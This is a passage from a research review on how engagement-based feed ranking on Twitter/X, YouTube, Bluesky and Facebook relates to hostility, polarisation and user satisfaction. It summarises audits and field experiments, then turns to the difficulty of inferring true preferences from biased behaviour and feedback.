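Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for users than an alternative the platform could have shown, it must either be more moreish (harder to stop watching) than the alternative or hold users' interest for longer while giving them less value per post. A long series of instructional videos does the latter when one short video would have been enough. This can happen even when users have no impulsive self. If v falls to 1.5 and q rises to 0.9, with p at zero, the user reads ten posts instead of five and gains 5 instead of 10. Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so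 engagement and welfare can rise together for a while before they diverge.

### Behaviour that could reveal the difference

A platform can't tell from the length of visits alone whether people are enjoying themselves or scrolling on impulse. It could also look at how often people come back. If a change makes each visit longer but fewer people visit, the content has probably become more moreish. The platform could also insert a suggested break into the feed. People who are enjoying themselves will mostly carry on afterwards, while many of those scrolling on impulse will leave. Another warning sign is more users turning on break reminders as engagement rises.

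Comparing types of content can help in the same way. When a platform introduces autoplay, which starts the next video unless the user intervenes, viewing of celebrity gossip might rise much more than viewing of educational science. That would suggest that gossip viewing depends more on impulse.

Surveys measure satisfaction more directly, but they produce far less data. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest using them to check when engagement can be trusted, for example by asking people after a visit whether their time was well spent. If satisfaction first rises with visit length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to leave.

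*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment whose results suggest that people are more likely to choose, and to enjoy, recommendations of what they actually want than of what they would ideally want. The results also suggest that recommendations of what people actually want leave them feeling that their time was less well spent, and less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

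The model covers how long people keep scrolling but not their replies. An angry reply is a plausible example of an impulsive act that a ranking formula counts as interest. But someone may also decide after careful thought that a politician's post deserves an answer, and be glad to see the next post too. To find out whether users want the posts that engagement ranking selects, researchers have to ask them.

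### Twitter's ranking against two alternatives

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied Twitter's engagement ranking in February 2023, shortly before Twitter published the ranking's weights. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and reported which emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether it expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents, and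 whether it had changed how they felt about their own side and the other side.

The table gives the difference between the engagement and chronological rankings in standard deviations, a measure of how much the tweets in the chronological feed varied. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Judgement | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
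|---|---|
| Author expresses anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author expresses sadness | +0.22 |
| Author expresses anxiety | +0.23 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Tweet is hostile to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader feels angry, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader feels better about own side | +0.08 |
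| Reader feels better about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. The largest effect on content is the increase in anger among political tweets, and the others are modest. The pattern was similar when GPT-4 judged the tweets in place of the participants, so the result does not depend on readers seeing hostility where there was none.

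Milli and colleagues expected the engagement ranking to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test which rankings keep users coming back. Readers felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The ranking therefore selected for emotional tweets, and most strongly for angry ones.

In Twitter's own tests, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. By that measure, users preferred the engagement ranking. But when asked, users said they preferred it only slightly for tweets overall, and they preferred the chronological feed for political tweets.

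The researchers also built a hypothetical third ranking from the roughly 20 tweets each person had judged. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see such tweets, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. These tweets expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than those in the engagement ranking, and fewer of them were hostile to political opponents.

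The selection based on stated preferences was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. People also didn't feel measurably better about their opponents after reading it than after reading the engagement feed. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make feeds calmer but leave people hearing mostly from their own side.

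Milli and colleagues contrast this with a Facebook study by Agan and others, in which engagement ranking showed people more posts by others of their own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. People may favour their own political side more deliberately than they favour their own race or religion. The increase in tweets from readers' own side also seems partly avoidable. Many tweets were tied because there were only three scores. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random, hostile tweets became much rarer and readers did not see more tweets from their own side.

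A pool of 20 tweets, half of them chosen for engagement, is a poor test of what ranking by stated preferences could do. People might welcome a polite tweet from the other side, but the pool may not have contained one. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. They judged every tweet, while people normally scroll past most of them. Finally, the study measured how people felt about their opponents just after reading one tweet. Only experiments that change people's feeds for weeks can measure lasting attitudes.

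### Replies and personal values on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked whether the posts that X promotes express the things its users care about. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 X users in the United States, chosen to match the population in ethnicity, gender and party. Each person rated the importance of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and from their For You feed, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

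The researchers then looked only at posts from followed accounts and estimated which values made X more likely to promote a post into For You. X was more likely to promote posts about tradition, obeying rules and the security of society, and less likely to promote posts about caring for others and being dependable.

A rank correlation compares these results with what each person cared about. It is 1 if two lists of values are in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The values in posts from followed accounts matched users' own values moderately well (0.302), with no difference between the parties. The values that X promoted did not match users' own (−0.150). The table shows the results by party.

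| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that X promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts that X promoted, replication | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Posts the user liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

X's ranking was close to neutral toward Republican users' values in both studies. It leaned away from Democratic users' values, but not strongly. Participants of both parties thought the ranking suited them better than it did.

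People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, so a ranking that learned mainly from likes and reposts should have promoted such posts. Epstein and colleagues point instead to replies, which made up only 6.8% of the reactions they recorded. X is known to have given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. At that rate, replies would have carried about two thirds of the total weight if the rest of the reactions had all been likes. Democrats tended to reply to posts that clashed with their values, so X might have learned to show them more such posts, which would have drawn more replies.

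The evidence for this loop is thin. The analysis of people's own reactions covers 961 reactions by 149 participants, and only about 65 of those (6.8%) were replies. The published weights dated from 2023, and X may have changed them by autumn 2024. The gap between the parties could also arise because the posts that drew the most reactions across X tended to express values that Republicans hold. Epstein and colleagues state that future work must test the mechanism causally.

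Stanford HAI's report on the study, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), claims that users are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with, but the study found this at most for replies by Democrats. The study also did not measure anger or hostility, and a calm post about tradition can clash with the values of someone who cares most about tolerance. The study's relevance to hostile content therefore depends on the assumption that people reply to posts they disagree with in order to argue.

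The best evidence on that point comes from X itself. The company did not answer a request for comment for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded on X. He wrote that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, and that the company had known that angry replies led people to see more of it. He said this is no longer the case. In July 2026, X multiplied the effect of the reply prediction by 15 for posts by a user's friends, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He didn't explain in the post how X measured the reduction.

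The 2023 weights illustrate how such a change would work, although X may now use others. If a friend wrote the pleasant post in the earlier example, its score would rise from 0.077 to 0.455, well above the 0.275 of a stranger's provoking post. But a provoking post by a friend would score 4.055. The change promotes friends over strangers, and people are perhaps less likely to be furious with their friends, but the ranking still wouldn't distinguish an angry reply from a kind one.

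### Anger and grievance on YouTube

In 2012, YouTube switched from ranking videos mainly by clicks to ranking them by viewing time, because ranking by clicks had encouraged misleading titles and thumbnails. Habib and Nithyanand (2025), in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, suspected that ranking by viewing time similarly rewards emotional videos.

The test used 560 automated accounts. Each account started from one video and then chose 100 more, one after another, each from the 20 that YouTube recommended next. One group of accounts always chose the video whose transcript contained the most words related to anger. Other groups chose videos by grievance, group identity, or negative or positive sentiment. Some control accounts chose at random, and others chose the video with the highest share of the letter "h", a preference that real viewers don't have.

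According to Habib and Nithyanand, YouTube recommended more angry or aggrieved videos to accounts that chose such videos than to control accounts, and placed them nearer the top of the list. The effect grew as the accounts watched more. It also appeared in the recommendations next to a fixed set of videos that the accounts had not chosen, so the recommendations seemed to reflect each account's earlier choices.

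But the recommendations that YouTube gave to visitors who had not signed in were often even closer to the chosen emotion. Those visitors had no viewing history, so YouTube could only use the current video and what other people had watched after it. Much of the effect may therefore come from the behaviour of previous viewers rather than from learning about one person. If earlier viewers followed angry videos with more angry videos, YouTube can recommend the same sequence to a newcomer after a single click.

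The experiment shows how YouTube responds to a viewer who always picks the angriest video on offer. Few people do this, so the results don't show that YouTube pushes an average viewer towards anger. Counting words also cannot distinguish an angry video from a calm discussion of anger. The paper is an unfinished preprint with placeholders such as "XX" for some numbers, and it gives two different figures for the number of starting videos in each category. Its results therefore deserve more caution than those of the two studies of Twitter and X.

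### Whether users choose the hostility themselves

Hostile posts may fill people's feeds because people follow hostile accounts. If so, ranking by engagement contributes little to the hostility, and a chronological feed would contain just as much of it. Many studies that link emotional words to sharing, including those by Brady and colleagues, cannot rule out this explanation because they don't account for whom people follow.

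This objection has proved largely right about extreme political videos on YouTube. Researchers once suspected that recommendations gradually drew ordinary viewers to these videos, but later work described by Milli and colleagues found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites. Habib and Nithyanand cite research by Hosseinmardi and others in which users were more likely to choose radical videos than YouTube was to recommend them.

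Twitter's chronological feed contains only tweets from accounts that the user follows. The tweets selected by the engagement ranking were angrier and more hostile than those in the chronological feed, so people's choice of accounts cannot explain all of the hostility. Similarly, Epstein and colleagues found that although people followed accounts that matched their values, X promoted posts from those accounts that did not.

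This test does not rule out a more careful version of the objection. A user might follow a journalist for both recipes and furious political threads, and secretly prefer the threads. Twitter offers no way to follow only the threads, so a ranking that promotes them might give the user what they would have chosen. This is why Milli and colleagues asked users about each tweet from their feeds separately. Users wanted the political tweets selected by the ranking less than those in the chronological feed, whereas a deliberate taste for angry politics should have made them want the ranked ones more. Some may have been embarrassed to admit that taste, but the survey was anonymous, and they did admit to another unflattering preference, since the tweets they said they wanted attacked the other side about as often as the tweets Twitter had chosen for them.

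Users seem to object to hostility mainly when they or their allies are the target. But ranking by engagement can promote attacks on either side, because users may reply angrily to attacks on their own side and like attacks on the other, and both count as engagement.

The chronological feed doesn't purely reflect what people would choose, either. Users often follow accounts that the engagement ranking first showed them, and authors who notice that angry posts reach more people may write more of them. Both effects would make the chronological feed angrier too, so comparing the two feeds on a single day would understate how much the ranking has contributed to that anger over the years.

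## Field experiments that change how feeds are ranked

To find out how reading hostile posts affects people over several weeks, researchers randomly assign similar people to different feeds for that long. A new ranking may change what people see without changing what they think or do, and people may or may not miss the hostile posts.

Platforms rarely let outsiders run such experiments, but researchers have found two ways to run them without the platforms' help. Bluesky, a social network much like X, lets researchers build custom feeds. On other platforms, volunteers can install a browser extension that reorders their feed before they see it.

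### What people see

William Brady, who also led the studies of moral-emotional words, published the Bluesky experiment with colleagues in *Nature* in May 2026. They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who were active on Bluesky, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. They randomly assigned each participant one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the November 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, to imitate X and Meta. Another showed the newest posts first. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", limited the influence of extreme users, partly by lowering the rank of posts from people who post unusually often.

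The engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the business school where Brady works, gives a figure of 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the 80% may apply only to outrage. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts used political language. If 24 of every 100 posts in a chronological feed were political, 57.3% more would be about 38.

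A referee criticized this kind of outcome when reviewing an early plan for the experiment, according to the peer review file for Nature's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. Counting the posts in a feed that the researchers had designed seemed to the referee "almost like a manipulation check". The objection is fair for the third feed, which was meant to show less of this content. It is weaker for the engagement feed, because Brady's team built that feed to predict reactions and the outrage was a by-product. The result shows what this type of ranking does on Bluesky, which may not match what X or Facebook does.

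X's own ranking changed the amount of politics much less. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues collected the first 100 posts in both of X's feeds from several hundred American users in summer 2023. Political posts made up 50.2% of the algorithmic feed and 46.5% of the chronological one. The feeds differed more in who wrote the posts. The algorithmic feed had about 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. Gauthier and colleagues classified posts by political leaning and type of account, but not by hostility.

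On Bluesky, the third feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, but the two university descriptions of how it achieved this differ. According to Northwestern, the ranking made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. According to Kellogg Insight, it only demoted accounts that engagement ranking promotes too much, regardless of what they posted. The plan that the referees read included moving toxic posts down, which supports Northwestern's description. If Northwestern's description is right, the experiment doesn't show that limiting a few extreme users is enough to make a feed less toxic.

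### What people believe about other users

Participants given the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, especially after the election. This belief about other people can change while a person's own feelings stay the same.

Users also became worse at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts, but the two accounts contradict each other on the direction of the error. According to Kellogg Insight, users thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it really was. Northwestern quotes Brady as saying that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", which would mean they thought it was more tolerant. Kellogg Insight's version is probably right, because both accounts describe the result as unexpected and Brady's explanation only makes sense if users underestimated tolerance. He says that toxic posts often start a fight,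 and people who see the fight conclude that others disapprove.

*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports a different mistake in four earlier studies of simulated feeds, with 7,295 participants. Engagement ranking filled the feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured the reader's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to post such things, which partly explained why they intended to post more of them. The norms in the simulated feeds and on Bluesky are not quite the same, since a moral or emotional post need not be toxic. A simulation may also leave out the angry replies that seem to have made Bluesky users think their network disapproved.

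Another referee pointed out that it is hard to call any of these beliefs mistaken. Researchers would need to know what users really find acceptable, and a feed full of toxic posts might change that too. If users' beliefs and their actual standards shifted by the same amount, people would be no more wrong than before.

### Feelings towards the other party

Affective polarisation is hostility towards the opposing party, often combined with loyalty to one's own. Researchers commonly measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party or its supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

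Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested whether hostile political posts lower these ratings. They recruited 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024 and told them to use X only in a browser, where an extension could reorder their For You feed. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including support for partisan violence, opposition to any cooperation with the other party and biased judgement of political facts. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes were classed as hostile and made up 10.6% of the average feed at the start.

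The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra flagged posts for others. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed unchanged. The table shows how each group differed from its controls.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
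| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while reading, on a scale of 0 to 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while reading, on a scale of 0 to 100 | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The researchers detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans. About three quarters of participants did not notice the extension affecting their experience, so few of them could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

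Stanford's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) compares the two-point change to about three years of change in American attitudes. The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the group with fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large. That imprecision may be why a 91% cut and a 23% increase seem to have had equal effects. The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared in the survey after the experiment. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that it is unknown whether the change in warmth lasts.

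A much longer experiment found a similar but smaller effect. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans between September 2024 and February 2025. They tested five rankings, choosing three through a competition among researchers and the other two themselves. A control group of 2,729 people kept the platforms' own rankings.

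| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defy expectations | Not significant |
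| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |

Polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankings, enough to move an average person past only about 1% of the population. On the thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 points in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, but that figure measures only warmth towards the other party. On that measure, the two effects differ by more than about 0.6 points.

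Stray and colleagues registered ten outcomes in advance, and polarisation was one of three that changed significantly. If a study has ten independent outcomes and none of them really changes, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold. But the estimates for all five rankings pointed towards less polarisation, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the rankings had no effect. Two earlier experiments also produced small reductions. People's empathy for the other side, their knowledge of the news and their support for partisan violence did not measurably change. Scholars disagree about whether affective polarisation leads to political violence, so it is uncertain how much a drop of 1.5 points matters.

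### Experiments that found no effect on polarisation

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users in several ways. They replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, and removed political advertisements. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. However, the chronological feed changed the political content people saw and led them to use the platforms less.

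In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 4,965 X users agreed to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching feeds in either direction did not change affective polarisation or party loyalty. But among people who had been using the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on moved political opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, about 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off did not shift opinions in either direction.

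Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry could explain the Meta results. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, that feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feed of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts it led them to. The Meta experiments could only turn off an algorithm people already used, so they could have missed an effect that had built up over years.

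Another possible explanation is that the participants who had been using the chronological feed react differently to the same posts. Only 24% had been using it, and they had to select it themselves. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but could not adjust for personality. The mechanism also concerns political opinions, so it doesn't explain why turning on the algorithm did not change hostility between the parties.

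### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved down or added | 7 days | About 2 points, in the expected direction |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 points smaller |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm turned on or off | 7 weeks | None detected |
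| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological feed, fewer reshares and others | Less than 6 months | None detected |

The most important difference is probably how much hostile content people saw. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of it and left the rest of the feed unchanged. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of those changes could cancel each other out. On X, it had more than twice as many posts from news organisations and fewer from entertainers. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, people could still see the usual rankings on their phones, where most social media use takes place.

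The effect of removing hostile posts also depends on how many the feed contains to begin with. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and the average was 32%. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* points out that the experiment also ran soon after an assassination attempt on Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the race. Removing hostile posts might have less effect in a politically quieter year.

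A longer experiment does not necessarily produce a larger effect. Seven weeks on a different X feed changed feelings towards the other party less than one week without hostile posts did. Duration matters more for whether an effect lasts. Stray and colleagues think people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, and most of their participants who answered the final survey had used their new ranking for longer than that. The smaller effect in their experiment could mean that the early benefit partly fades, but their weaker change to the feed would explain it equally well.

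Whether a ranking seems to matter can also depend on which outcomes a study measures. If Gauthier and colleagues had asked only about party loyalty and affective polarisation, they would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect. They suggest that such feelings are harder to shift in a few weeks than opinions about current events.

These experiments can also miss small effects. Gauthier and colleagues' results imply a margin of error of roughly 0.035 standard deviations for people who turned the algorithm on, so the study could have missed an effect of 0.027. The Bluesky experiment was even less likely to detect an effect that small. A referee calculated that its original plan, with 1,600 people, could detect changes in attitudes of about 0.10 standard deviations, several times larger than most in this field. The final sample of 2,000 could detect only slightly smaller changes.

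In a commentary that Beckwith quotes, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that "what is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok". Findings about one platform also might not hold in a different year, because platforms change their ranking. X has done so several times since 2023.

None of these experiments can show what would happen if a platform changed the ranking for everyone. The participants' friends still saw the old feed, and politicians and journalists still wrote for it. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, because people would have less reason to write angry posts. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

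### Whether people become less hostile themselves

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. On Bluesky, the engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. Hardly any of them reacted to toxic or moral-emotional posts. Brady takes this as a sign that small fringe groups write most of the extreme posts and supply most of the reactions to them. A ranking that learns from those reactions then shows the posts to everyone else.

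Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, did find a change in what people wrote. For six weeks in 2022, their browser extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half of 742 users. It hid any text that a classifier predicted more than 30% of people would call toxic. This removed 7% of what users would have seen and lowered the average toxicity of the rest by 73%. The extension never hid users' own posts and comments, but those written by users with filtered feeds became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

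The researchers call toxicity contagious, but part of the effect may occur simply because people can't send angry replies to posts they don't see. Either way, the people they might have insulted would benefit. The participants were also heavy desktop users, most of whom had responded to an advertisement on Twitter. They may argue online more than the Bluesky participants, who had little hostile behaviour to reduce.

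### What users and platforms lose

Hiding toxic posts reduced engagement and revenue on the platforms. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues combined time spent, reactions, posts, advertisements seen and other measures into one index, which fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook dropped by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%. Users saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. The researchers estimated the lost revenue at about $440 in total over the six weeks.

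Users spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other sites such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing, and their total time online did not fall. If only one platform reduces toxicity, it may therefore lose visitors to its competitors.

This loss of engagement doesn't show that users missed the toxic posts. In a separate experiment, the same researchers varied the toxicity of posts shown to 4,120 people. People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing for doing so. The researchers then asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in a later task. There was only suggestive evidence that they wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one. They wanted about the same amount for a post that merely contained swearing as for a neutral one, and they found it more entertaining than a clean version. So people may click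 on hateful posts out of curiosity and still prefer not to see them, while a filter that also removes swearing takes away something they enjoy.

Moving hostile posts down seems to reduce engagement less than hiding them does. An early version of Piccardi and colleagues' *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) found no significant change in time spent, likes, reposts or replies. But The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that participants shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. In the early version, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that is generally true, a platform could demote hostile political posts and keep much of the engagement from political posts overall.

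Under Stray and colleagues' rankings, people spent on average about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. If X's own ranking already maximises time spent, it is odd that outsiders could increase it. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could improve their effect on society without losing business. The exception was Diverse Approval, which reduced time on X and did not significantly reduce polarisation.

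However, participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by an average of 0.038 standard deviations across the five rankings. Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064) accounted for most of the decline. The ranking that moved toxic posts down did not significantly worsen people's experience. People may therefore mind having toxic posts moved down less than seeing strangers' posts in their feeds, especially posts that report depressing news or contradict their views. Add News also reduced polarisation the most, so a ranking that improves relations between the parties can make a feed less pleasant.

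After the election, Bluesky users with the diversified feed said they enjoyed the platform more than users with the engagement feed did. This is the most hopeful result for a company worried about losing users, but Bluesky's users lean left, and many may have been especially tired of political outrage after that election.

### Ranking by what users say they value

Researchers chose the rankings in all these experiments. A platform could instead ask users what they care about and rank posts accordingly. The labelling method that Epstein and colleagues used to audit X's feed would let a platform rank posts about caring for others higher in one user's feed and posts about tradition higher in another's.

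Ranking posts by a person's values risks creating an echo chamber. People already follow accounts that share their values, so the ranking would select the most agreeable posts from an already agreeable feed. When Milli and colleagues picked the tweets that each person said they wanted, the selection was calmer but left out much of the other political side. Asking about values might work better than asking about individual tweets, because someone who values tolerance or curiosity could see thoughtful posts from opponents. But it could work worse if the language model treats the other party's moral vocabulary as a sign of different values.

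Exposing people to the other side against their wishes also has drawbacks, as the complaints about Challenging Stereotypes suggest. The 2020 Facebook experiment gives some reason to worry less about echo chambers, since showing people fewer like-minded sources did not reduce their polarisation. But this is different from showing them more opposing sources, and neither audit kept people on a feed ranked by declared values or preferences for long enough to find out how it would affect them.

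Piccardi and colleagues have published the code of their extension, so users or independent developers could build similar rankings without waiting for a platform to do it. Users who installed such an extension would have to decide how much disagreement they wanted to see, and those who most enjoy arguments would probably be the least likely to install it.

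## Correcting for biased feedback

To correct a biased judgement, a developer needs to know what the person would have chosen without the bias. The developer can't infer this from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and patterns of error, including combinations with opposite preferences.

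### One choice, two explanations

In their example, Alice and Bob are playing poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing with great confidence. Instead of folding, she calls, so the better hand wins the money. Perhaps she wants the money and expects to win because of the odds. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win big, and expects to lose because he seems sure of himself. Her call fits both explanations, even though they assume opposite wishes and opposite beliefs.

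Comparisons of chatbot answers are ambiguous in the same way. The usual formula for how people choose between answers a and b can include a rationality parameter, β:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (r(a) − r(b))))

The higher β is, the more consistently people choose the answer with the higher reward. At zero they choose at random, and below zero they tend to choose the worse answer. With β at 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. (Shapira and colleagues used the same letter for the strength of optimisation, which is a different quantity.) Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 62% of the time. All of these explanations fit:

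| β | Reward of the agreeing answer minus reward of the correction | Predicted share choosing the agreeing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 0.5 | +1 | 62% |
| −1 | −0.5 | 62% |

The choices determine only the product of β and the difference in reward, which is 0.5 in every row. In the last row, raters want the correction but tend not to pick it. More comparisons would make the 62% estimate more precise but would not rule out any row.

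Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can't show which actions reflect a person's preferences and which reflect errors. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's errors. If a pair fits the behaviour, the pair with both signs reversed fits it too. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, which is more than any dataset could provide. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour and can change with the order of the questions.

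Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. That doesn't help here if the length of the shortest computer program measures simplicity, because reversing two signs adds almost nothing to a program. A theory in which people never err and want exactly what they do is probably simpler than the truth. A realistic theory would have to include details such as how far an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and why it does so more for chocolate than for wine. (Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but do not prove it.)

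### Assumptions that break the tie

The data don't rule out the last row of the table, but almost everyone would reject it because of an assumption about people, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They point out that people must share such assumptions, because they constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree. Correction is therefore possible, but every method depends on a claim about what counts as an error, whether it is a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, extra training pairs against jargon, a filter for toxic text or a feed with fewer hostile posts.

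The most common assumption, noisy rationality, is that people make random mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones, which rules out a negative β. Ordinary RLHF and much of inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour, rely on this assumption. But if most raters make the same mistake on some kind of question, these methods treat the mistake as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and others that instead assumes particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimates them together with the person's preferences.

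According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), economists often assume that they know how much people discount the future and that people's expectations match what happens. If we knew that Alice had based her decision on the actual odds, her call would show that she wanted money. In other cases, economists treat the reward as known and infer the beliefs. Knowing that Alice wanted money would let us infer from her call that she expected to win.

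Knowing the bias is not always enough to correct it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) analyses people who discount the future inconsistently, for example by planning to save and then spending. Even unlimited data and the right model of their discounting generally don't identify their rewards precisely enough to calculate what they should do under a different form of discounting. A developer who knows exactly how an impatient user errs could therefore still be unable to work out what that user would choose if they were more patient.

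An observer can also learn more by changing the person's situation. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies mathematical models of users who repeatedly choose between options and learn from the results. Suppose a tool works 40% of the time, and a user remembers every success correctly but remembers half of the failures as successes. The tool then seems to the user to work 70% of the time. Someone who sees only the user's choices cannot distinguish this user from an unbiased one whose tool works 70% of the time.

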